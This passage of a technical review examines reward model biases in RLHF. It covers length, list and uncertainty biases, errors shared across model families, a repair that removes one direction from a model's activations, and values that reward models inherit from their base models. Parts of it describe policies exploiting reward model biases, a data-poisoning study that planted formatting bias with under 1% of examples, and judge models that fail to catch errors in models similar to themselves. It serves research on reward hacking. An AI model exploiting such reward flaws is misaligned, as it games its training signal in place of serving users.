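The penalized score grows with length whenever m is larger than s. With m = 0.5 and s = 0.1, a response ten units longer gains 4 points even after the penalty. The differences between the models' length bonuses also grow with length, but every model still gives longer responses a bonus.

The explanations predict different results when the data or the base model changes.

| Source of the error | Preference data | Same base model, new preference data | New base model, same preference data |
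|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Feature predicts the label | Error changes | Error remains |
| Shared pretraining | Feature may be neutral | Error tends to remain | Error may change |
| Shared extrapolation | Feature may predict the label only weakly | Error shrinks if the data cover extreme cases | Error remains if the new model extends the same trend |

These causes can also act together. A reward model extrapolates by extending a trend, which must come from the preference data or the checkpoint.

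### Why do lists take over?

Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a reward model could not have learned to favour them from their frequency alone. Equal frequencies can still hide a preference for lists. Suppose 1,000 comparisons contain exactly one list each, and the list is preferred in 500 of them despite often being the less accurate answer. The raters may then have favoured lists enough to offset their lower accuracy.

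| Comparison | Number | People choose the list |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers equally accurate | 400 | 260 (65%) |
| List less accurate | 600 | 240 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 500 (50%) |

Overall, people choose the list exactly half the time. A Bradley–Terry model that can detect accuracy fits these choices best when it adds 0.62 points for a list and subtracts 1.02 for lower accuracy. A policy can then gain 0.62 points by reformatting an accurate answer as a list.

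Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found a similar pattern in other data. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature, such as list formatting, and asked people which version they preferred. List formatting correlated substantially more strongly with human preference in these pairs than in ordinary training data, where other differences between the answers obscure the correlation. Their reward models preferred lists roughly as much as people did.

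A preference for lists can also come from very few examples. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) added biased examples to a preference dataset from which formatting biases had been removed. Even when these examples made up less than 1% of the data, they were enough to give reward models a substantial formatting bias, which policies then exploited. A change that small would be hard to detect in a comparison of 8% with 8%.

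The preference data therefore remain a plausible source, though nobody has run a regression on the chat data to test whether lists predict preference when accuracy and length are held fixed. Extrapolation explains the lists less well than it explains the long summaries. The optimised summaries were much longer than those in the data, whereas the reward models were trained on thousands of lists. Few of those lists, however, answered questions that didn't call for one. Shared pretraining is harder to assess because all five checkpoints came from one recipe.

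### Tracing biases to the preference data

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on a widely used preference dataset from the AI company Skywork. They studied lists, length, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they made pairs of answers to 100 questions and took the majority vote of three people on each pair.

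In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The reward models could have learned both preferences from these labels, but they favored the features much more than people did. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models contradicted the human majority more than half the time.

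The researchers then added comparisons in which the rejected answer was rewritten to contain one of the biases, and retrained the reward models. Their average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness, by 22.8 percentage points, and by only 3.4 points for length. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the original models had already matched people and the new data overcorrected them.

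This experiment shows that preference data can change a bias, but not that the data caused it. Counterexamples can also overcome a preference that comes from the checkpoint, as Lovering's experiments with grammatical features showed. The published averages combine the Gemma and Llama models, so we can't tell from them whether the two families had the same biases.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model before and after training on 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic, the source of the chat data that Eisenstein's group used. The model had already been trained on three other preference datasets. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence. The researchers regressed the reward on all the features, with a separate constant for each prompt, so each coefficient estimates the effect of one feature with the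 others held fixed.

Training reversed the effect of harmlessness, from −0.85 to +2.09 points, and weakened the effect of eloquence, from 1.40 to 0.81. The remaining preference for eloquence can't be attributed to pretraining, because the earlier datasets may have caused it.

After training, the reward model still contradicted the human label on 26% of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's labels often agreed with the reward model on these pairs. Excluding ties, its labels matched the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it ranked wrongly both times. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two models may represent helpfulness and harmlessness similarly despite their separate training, but they could not test this without the pretraining data. Mistaken human labels would produce the same pattern, and the human labels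 were probably noisy, since GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs.

### What reward models carry over to new comparisons

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated what reward models learn as a general rule from what they learn about particular examples. They fine-tuned the same one-billion-parameter Llama model on 25 random subsets of a preference dataset. Each comparison appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five, which let them calculate

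memorisation = P(human choice | comparison in training) − P(human choice | comparison held out)

where P is the average probability that the reward models gave to the response people had chosen. They did this for two datasets, with about 58,000 and 137,000 comparisons.

The reward models usually predicted held-out comparisons correctly when people had chosen the longer or more complex response. When people had chosen the simpler one, the models often predicted that choice only if the comparison had been in their training data. In one dataset, the preferred response in the most heavily memorised comparisons was typically very short, sometimes a single word. The models similarly predicted that people would prefer responses that complied with a request, and had to memorise the cases where people preferred a refusal. A reward model of this kind can fit the exceptions in its training data and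 still rely on length when scoring new responses from a policy.

The reward models also learned features of how researchers had collected the datasets. One dataset contained responses from 21 language models, and which model had written a response was among the strongest predictors of the reward models' performance. The reward models had apparently learned to recognise the styles of popular models. In the other dataset, they did much worse on held-out comparisons from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Any checkpoint that can represent such features could learn to use them, so reward models trained on the same data could share the resulting errors.

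All 25 runs started from one base model, so the study can't show how much of the length bias comes from the data and how much from the checkpoint. A smaller experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions. The results show only associations, and each estimate for held-out comparisons is based on only five runs.

### Shared errors across model families

If the shared error comes partly from pretraining, models from different companies should also make some of the same mistakes, since they learn from much of the same public text. The largest comparisons use language models answering multiple-choice questions instead of reward models scoring responses.

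*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

They then used regression to estimate how much of this agreement depends on what two models have in common. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points, and a shared architecture added 7.6. About nine-tenths of the average agreement above chance was therefore present without a shared developer or architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors.

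Random guessing is too low a baseline, though, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same wrong option more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the count of shared errors, because models that agree on the right answer are marked wrong together.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, a task closer to reward modelling. They measured each model's error by subtracting human ratings from its ratings. Errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was only 0.02 higher for models from the same company, and this difference was not statistically significant. Inconsistencies in the human ratings would also raise the correlation, because they affect every model's error.

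Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that uses the probability a model gives to each option:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer if each picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is that probability for independent models that are as accurate as the two being compared and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, if two models each give the correct answer a 60% probability on four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.6² + 0.4²/3 = 0.41. An observed agreement of 0.60 would give a κ of 0.32.

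The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. In a preliminary analysis, the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to make models' errors much more diverse. Shared architecture is therefore a less likely cause than shared training text or similar instruction data.

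Similar errors can also affect evaluation. Goel's group asked nine language models to judge answers from 39 others without showing them the correct solutions. On average, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the judged model's similarity to the judge. This is partly because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but after controlling for accuracy the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. A judge is likely to accept a mistake it would have made itself, and a reward model could fail to catch a policy's errors for the same reason.

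These studies make it plausible that shared pretraining causes common errors, but most of the mistakes they measured concern facts and reasoning. A bias toward lists or long answers may behave differently. Model families also differ in some respects. Christian and colleagues found different values in Llama- and Gemma-based reward models trained on the same data.

### Biases in five strong reward models

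*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models directly. Skywork trained three of them with the same procedure, one on Llama-3.1-8B and two on different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The Allen Institute for AI built another, also on Llama-3.1-8B. The last was an older model from the OpenAssistant project, built on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT.

The researchers measured length bias on school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without being more or less correct. Each reward model compared an incorrect answer with a correct one, first in a concise version and then in a verbose version more than twice as long. They measured bias against uncertainty by adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers on four benchmarks. The table shows how much each change altered the reward model's accuracy, in percentage points, before and after a repair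 described below.

| Reward model | Base model | Verbose answer, before | After repair | Uncertain answer, before | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | −9.4 | +3.6 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | −30.6 | +1.5 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | −23.1 | −1.8 |
| Skywork | Llama-3.1-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | −27.1 | −0.8 |
| Allen Institute | Llama-3.1-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | −22.6 | −0.5 |

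The older model strongly favoured verbose answers, but the four newer ones penalised them. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. The three Skywork models, which were trained with the same procedure on different base models, are within 6.4 points of one another. The two Llama models, which come from different developers, are 17.5 points apart. Length bias in this test seems to depend more on the preference data and training procedure than on the base model. Because there is only one reward model of each kind, some of these differences could be due to the fine-tuning seed.

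All five models penalised uncertainty, so this is a good candidate for an error common to several families. Human raters may prefer confident answers, or the base models may already associate confidence with quality, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The reward models also shared a preference for one style of writing. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of each of ten language models, relative to the other nine, and correlated this with the response's reward. All five reward models tended to give higher rewards to responses more typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. None of the five was built on that model, and the four newer ones favoured its style over that of their own base model. The shared preference could come from similar training data, but responses in that style may also have been better.

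### Repairing a bias inside the reward model

The repair removes one direction from the final token's vector h. To find the direction for length, Fein's group averaged the vectors of verbose answers, subtracted the average for concise answers and scaled the result to length 1. Calling this direction p, they replaced h with

h′ = h − (p · h)p

If the output layer is linear with weights w, this has exactly the same effect as changing the weights:

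w · h′ = [w − (w · p)p] · h

The repair therefore tests whether a bias comes from the weight the output layer gives to a single direction. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only those weights, for attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also works on a finished reward model and targets five style biases, including length and the number of paragraphs.

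The repair removed nearly all of the uncertainty bias in every model. It also worked well on length bias in four of the five models but barely changed Skywork's Llama model. It reduced the models' sensitivity to the position of an answer in a list of options in some cases but had no clear effect in others. The length repair lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The benefit was modest when the reward models chose among 64 solutions to new mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because the DeBERTa model improved.

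Where the repair succeeds, the vector already contains enough information to rank responses without the bias, but the output layer was weighting it badly. Kirichenko's group reached a similar conclusion about image classifiers by retraining their output layers. The result for uncertainty also shows that an error found in several model families can still be easy to correct without a new checkpoint or an ensemble.

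Sycophancy was harder to repair. The test used questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models followed the suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement made some of them less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but also less likely to follow right ones. On one benchmark, the rate at which Skywork's Qwen3-8B model followed wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. When its own answer was wrong and the user's was right, the rate at which it followed the user fell from 57.0% to 16.8%.

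Changing one weight can't fix this, because agreement is good when the user is right and bad when the user is wrong. The reward has to depend on agreement and correctness together. Removing a bias can also weaken the reward for quality if the two features overlap. Suppose quality and the bias lie along directions a and p, both of length 1, with a · p = 0.8, and the output layer's weights w give them scores of w · a = 1 and w · p = 0.5. Removing the p component from w lowers the score for quality to 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, a loss of 40%.

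To check how h represented each bias, Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect the bias from h, removed the direction it used, and trained another. They measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. For length in the Allen Institute's model, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so a single direction held almost all the information that a linear classifier could use. In the smallest Skywork model, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so other directions also carried information about length. Even the first classifier separated harmful from helpful agreement poorly in every model, with AUCs between 0.491 and 0.771.

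A failed repair therefore suggests that a bias is spread over several directions, overlaps with something useful or depends on a combination of features. The repair's success or failure does not show whether the bias came from pretraining or from the preference data, because Fein's group repaired only finished reward models, and fine-tuning had already set the output layer's weights and changed the vectors they act on.

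## Reward models inherit values from their base model

If two reward models learn from the same preference data but start from different base models, any difference in their scores that persists across random seeds must come from the base models. Researchers have used this method mainly to study values, meaning which things a reward model scores as good when the preference data contain little about them.

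### Scoring every one-token answer

A reward model can score one-token responses so quickly that researchers can test every token in its vocabulary. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* and called the method exhaustive token search. They paired the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with each token as the response, then sorted the tokens by score. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma's about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. The search finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, even ones that no language model would write.

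The group tested ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. One developer had trained two of them, one from each family, on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". The gap was small in the Llama-based model, which gave "freedom" 3.36 and "LOVE" 3.25. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model mostly to fragments of code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups.

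In their 2026 paper, the researchers compared whole rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Base model alone accounted for about 27% of the variance in how the rankings differed. But most of this effect disappeared in a regression that also included developer, model size and RewardBench rank (p < 0.10 for the base model).

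A regression on these ten models can hardly separate the effect of the base model from that of leaderboard position. Three of the four Gemma-based models ranked second, third and fifth, and all six Llama-based models ranked between tenth and twentieth. Those three Gemma-based models also had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion. Public reward models could therefore suggest an inherited difference but not establish its cause.

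The 2025 paper also contains evidence of errors that both families share. The researchers had the reward models rank more than 7,000 topics from Wikipedia and compared the results with 1.8 million choices by visitors to a public website. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, which means that, ignoring ties, they put a pair of topics in the same order about 78% of the time. Between a reward model and the human ranking, the average τ was only 0.29, or about 65% agreement by the same measure. People ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the reward models was 320. The visitors saw pictures and were probably not a representative group, so part of the disagreement may come from how the human ranking was collected.

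### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues (2026) then moved from two words to two lists of words. Psychologists distinguish agency, which is pursuing individual goals, from communion, which is forming and keeping relationships. A dictionary compiled and validated by other researchers assigns words such as "success" and "skills" to agency, and "love" and "friends" to communion.

The group also increased the number of prompts to 54, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Each set of 27 combined three adjectives (such as "greatest" and "best"), three endings (such as "ever" and "of all time") and three ways of requesting a single word. For every reward model and prompt, they took the median rank of the words on each list.

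When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The average ranks differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ranks for each word list were normally distributed with equal spread, a random rank from the family that favours the list would be higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time.

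This difference is relative, because both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The prompts about the worst thing served as a control. A model might score "freedom" highly after any question, perhaps because the word is common, and it would then rank "freedom" highly as the worst thing too. The 2025 paper had found some evidence of such a frequency effect, since many of the models scored more common words higher even after the researchers allowed for how positive the words were. But the pattern reversed on the negative prompts, with Llama-based models ranking communion words higher and Gemma-based models ranking agency words higher.

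A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. For positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. For negative prompts, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a general tendency to score those words highly for both kinds of prompt.

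### The split before reward training

If reward models inherit this difference, the language models they start from should already have it. The group ranked 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists by the probability that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B each gave them as the answer. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, with the same reversal for negative prompts. The split appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so instruction tuning cannot be its only source.

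The statistical tests were highly significant, but they treated the 54 prompts as separate observations, even though the prompts are rewordings of just two questions. The results show that the split in these two models persists when the questions are reworded, but they are weaker evidence about other questions.

The probabilities and the rewards come from different output layers and from vectors at different tokens, so the architecture does not force them to match. Something in the shared weights must link the two, but Christian and colleagues do not identify it. One plausible explanation is that a base model that treats freedom as a typical good thing also makes that association easy to extract.

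### The reward implied by two language models

The researchers also expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. Suppose reinforcement learning starts from a language model π₁ and maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty with weight β:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₁), with y drawn from π

Define a new distribution that raises the probability of high-reward responses:

π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

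Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π₂)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π₂, so π₂ is the best possible policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect their order. We can therefore work backwards from any two language models that give every response some probability. The log-ratio of their probabilities is the reward that would turn one into the other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, this reward ranks the answers by how much more probable they are under Llama than under Gemma, even though Llama was not trained from Gemma.

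In practice, the raw log-ratio mostly finds junk. Both models give most tokens a tiny probability, and the ratio of two tiny numbers can be enormous. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With p for the probability under Gemma and q for the probability under Llama, the score is

½(p + q)(ln q − ln p)

The following invented probabilities show the effect.

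| Token | p (Gemma) | q (Llama) | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.48 |
| Love | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 | −0.48 |
| Code fragment | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

Ranked by log-ratio alone, the code fragment would come first. The weighting moves it to the middle of the ranking because both models are very unlikely to produce it. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of each score without changing its size. The weighted score is not strictly the reward that turns Gemma into Llama, since it also depends on how likely either model is to give the answer.

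To check the method, the group fine-tuned Gemma to answer these questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", then tested whether eight candidate scores could recover them. The weighted score and one other candidate recovered all ten, but swapping the models changed the other score's ranking.

The method, applied to the real models, ranked "Freedom" first among the 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share, and "Love" second from last, just above a formatting symbol. The group repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of seven Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size. This growth may partly reflect greater confidence in the larger models. If a larger Gemma concentrates its probability on "Love", its probability for "Freedom"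 shrinks towards zero and the log-ratio rises, even if it ranks the tokens in the same order.

Several other high-scoring tokens were fragments such as "Un" and "Cur". "Un" could begin either "Unity", which is a communion word, or "Unlimited", and a search over single tokens doesn't show which. Also, a word that is one token for Llama may be two for Gemma.

### Training reward models on identical data

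The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings for both. They used two datasets that don't overlap. Skywork's has about 77,000 comparisons, and from Unified Feedback they drew subsets of 13,000 to 106,000. They saved the Skywork-trained models every 1,000 steps and ran the exhaustive search on each saved version.

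The gap between the two models' agency and communion rankings was widest in the first saved version, narrowed over the first four, and stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. Both models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

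The gap stopped narrowing when the rankings as a whole had nearly stopped changing. By step 4,000 of 9,578, the τ between the current and final rankings was about 0.75 for Llama and 0.85 for Gemma, so roughly nine in ten token pairs were already in their final order. The plateau therefore shows that this training run had largely finished changing the rankings, but it does not rule out further change with more data.

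More data reduced the gap, and the choice of dataset made little difference. The paper estimates that it takes about 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. That is close to the largest amount tested, so the exact figure has little data to support it. Training on the larger subsets also took more steps. With two passes through the data and 16 comparisons per step, 13,000 comparisons take about 1,600 steps and 106,000 take about 13,000. Either the extra comparisons or the extra steps could have narrowed the gap.

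The published comparison has only one final model for each combination of base model and dataset, so it can't estimate how much results vary between training runs. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap, since the gap has the same direction across datasets and among ten public models from five developers. But chance could still explain irregularities in how the gap shrinks.

An exploratory extension suggests that the gap can last longer. It used reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did. On the Skywork data, this preference did not weaken during training and may have grown. The gap with Llama persisted even at the largest amount of data.

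The group also examined two public reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, each trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and found a large gap between them. These models keep the original output layer alongside the new one, and their training includes a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text from its internal vectors. Preserving those vectors should also preserve any preferences they carry. Kumar's group found that preserving pretrained features can improve accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, so the same method may improve a reward model while keeping an inherited bias. The "Love" and "Freedom" models from the 2025 paper were trained this way, which makes them a favourable case for finding inherited values.

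### What determines how much data is enough

A thousand comparisons can drastically change a reward model if they all favour the same kind of answer. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 comparisons from a single field, either medical or financial advice, in which the preferred answer was harmful. It tested them on 799 pairs of answers from eight fields. The original language model gave the harmful answer a higher likelihood in 24.8% of pairs. The table shows how often each trained model favoured the harmful answer.

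| Trained model | Medical training data | Financial training data |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, ordinary fine-tuning | 54.2% | 56.1% |
| Language model, DPO | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Reward model | 87.6% | 95.5% |

The reward models changed most, although the measures differ. Training directly adjusts a reward model's score, while the language model's figure comes from comparing the average likelihood of the tokens in each answer.

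This result is compatible with a gap that persists after tens of thousands of comparisons. The harmful comparisons all concerned the preference being tested, whereas ordinary chat comparisons rarely pit freedom against love. In the earlier two-feature example, training quickly fits what most of the data have in common and corrects a shortcut only as fast as counterexamples appear. Correcting an inherited preference therefore depends on how many comparisons bear on it, so 100,000 is not a general threshold. A developer who knew about a particular bias might need far fewer comparisons aimed at it.

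The reward model trained only on medical advice also favoured harmful answers in 97% of legal pairs. It evidently learned something more general than a preference for bad medical advice, and the features that made this generalisation easy presumably came from the checkpoint. Training on preference data can reverse a reward model's inherited preference while the model still relies on inherited features.

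### Limits of the evidence

One-word answers are unlike most of the responses on which developers train reward models, so the preference data leave their scores largely undetermined. This makes them a good place to look for inherited preferences, but a poor guide to the size of the effect in a normal conversation. Christian and colleagues (2025) cite their searches for longer answers as early evidence that the findings generalise. These two- and three-token searches used a single Gemma-based model, so they could not test whether the difference between families also holds for longer answers.

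Low-rank adaptation may also have helped the differences survive, since it limits how the weights can change, but the researchers did not compare it with full fine-tuning. The evidence covers three model families, and the controlled training used only models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The experiments identify the base model as the source of the differences, but they do not show which part of its history is responsible, because the families differ in much more than a pretraining seed. The researchers also did not train policies against the reward models, so the effect on a finished chat assistant is only inferred from the highest-scoring tokens.

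A difference in values is also not necessarily an error, because the checkpoint error u is defined relative to a true reward, and there may be no correct answer to whether love is greater than freedom. Suppose reward model A scores "Freedom" one point higher relative to "Love" than reward model B does. If the developer intends a particular gap between the two scores, the models' errors in that gap must add up to at least one point. At least one model is then off by half a point or more, but the scores alone don't show which. If the developer considers both answers equally good, any strong preference is a mistake.

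*RewardBench 2* includes a test for this last case. It uses questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether a reward model's scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right answers. Among the best models trained on the same combined preference data, one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 87.6, one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 76.4, and one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Allen Institute model derived from Llama 3.1, scored 60.6. The base model therefore affects how evenly a reward model treats equally good answers.

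Averaging reward models from several families doesn't determine which values are right. An average of Llama, Gemma and Qwen would lean towards communion because two of the three do. General benchmarks are little help in choosing a family by its values. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that a reward model's benchmark rank does not predict its gender or occupational bias.

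### Politeness and honesty in language models

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar persistence in language models during preference training. It studied how models balance honesty and kindness. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The model chooses among eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

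The researchers fitted these choices to a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech. The probability of a reply u grows with its utility:

P(u) ∝ exp(αU), where U = ω₁ · information + ω₂ · kindness + ω₃ · presentation

Information measures how well the reply conveys the speaker's real opinion, and kindness measures how favourable the listener would infer that opinion to be. Presentation measures how well the reply makes the speaker appear to have a chosen balance φ between the two, where φ = 1 means all information and φ = 0 means all kindness. Fitting the formula gives the weights ω, the balance φ, and α, which measures how consistently the model picks the reply with the highest utility.

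Murthy's group trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets each, using both DPO and PPO. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Qwen gave more weight to information and less to presentation than Llama did, whatever the dataset or method. Both models put more weight on information when trained on UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, than when trained on Anthropic's data, but neither dataset made the two models converge.

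The balance φ was an exception. With PPO, it moved to about 0.7 in all four combinations, while with DPO it still differed between the two base models. One possible reason is that every PPO run used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3 and was among the ten that Christian and colleagues tested. A shared reward model could pull different policies towards the values it rewards, which would spread a bias inherited from Llama 3 to other model families. The experiment did not test this explanation because it used only one reward model.

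### Reward models and their own lineage

Reward models also score text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. RewardBench 2 tested this by having reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Some of the eight write better answers than others, so a high rank for Qwen's responses could just reflect better answers. The paper therefore compared how different reward models ranked the same responses. Qwen-based reward models ranked Qwen's responses higher than the other reward models did, and the same held for Llama and Tulu.

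The lean was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by preference data. The data also had an effect, as reward models trained on comparisons that included Tulu's responses favoured Tulu more than those trained on Skywork's data.

This fits the finding by Fein and colleagues that five reward models all favoured the style of one Qwen model, although none of them was built on it. Reward models can all share one preference and also have a smaller one that depends on lineage. If neither reflects real quality, the shared preference would count as error in c and the lineage-dependent one as error in u.

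Evidence from language models that judge text directly is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a judge's own output, but it compared models from only two companies and could not rule out an effect of 3 to 12 percentage points, the range other studies have reported for related models. It also cites work showing that judges favour text they find highly predictable, whoever wrote it. A base model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so if reward models behave similarly, a preference for text from related models may be a preference for predictable text.

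Part of what a reward model inherits comes from the instruction training that follows pretraining. *RewardBench 2* compared reward models trained on the same preference data but built on different models, all derived from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint. The best reward model built on the pretrained checkpoint itself averaged 64.9%, compared with 68.2% for one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT and 72.8% for one built on Meta's own instruction-tuned version.

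Lineage had its largest practical effect in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the Tulu 3 8B SFT policy with PPO against 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tasks, which was 54.1 before training. They used the same reward models for best-of-16 selection on a different set of tasks. The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models.

| Reward models | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
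|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with Tulu preference data | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, with Skywork data only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models were the most accurate and the best at selecting responses, yet they barely improved the policy in PPO. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove this gap. Tulu and Llama Instruct share their pretrained weights, so the gap must have arisen after pretraining. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three Llama-based models.

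Developers may want to mix base models so that their reward models do not all inherit the same preferences. A reward model from another lineage may make different mistakes, but it may also train the policy less effectively. The RewardBench 2 experiments did not include an ensemble, so they don't show whether averaging reward models from different lineages would avoid this problem.
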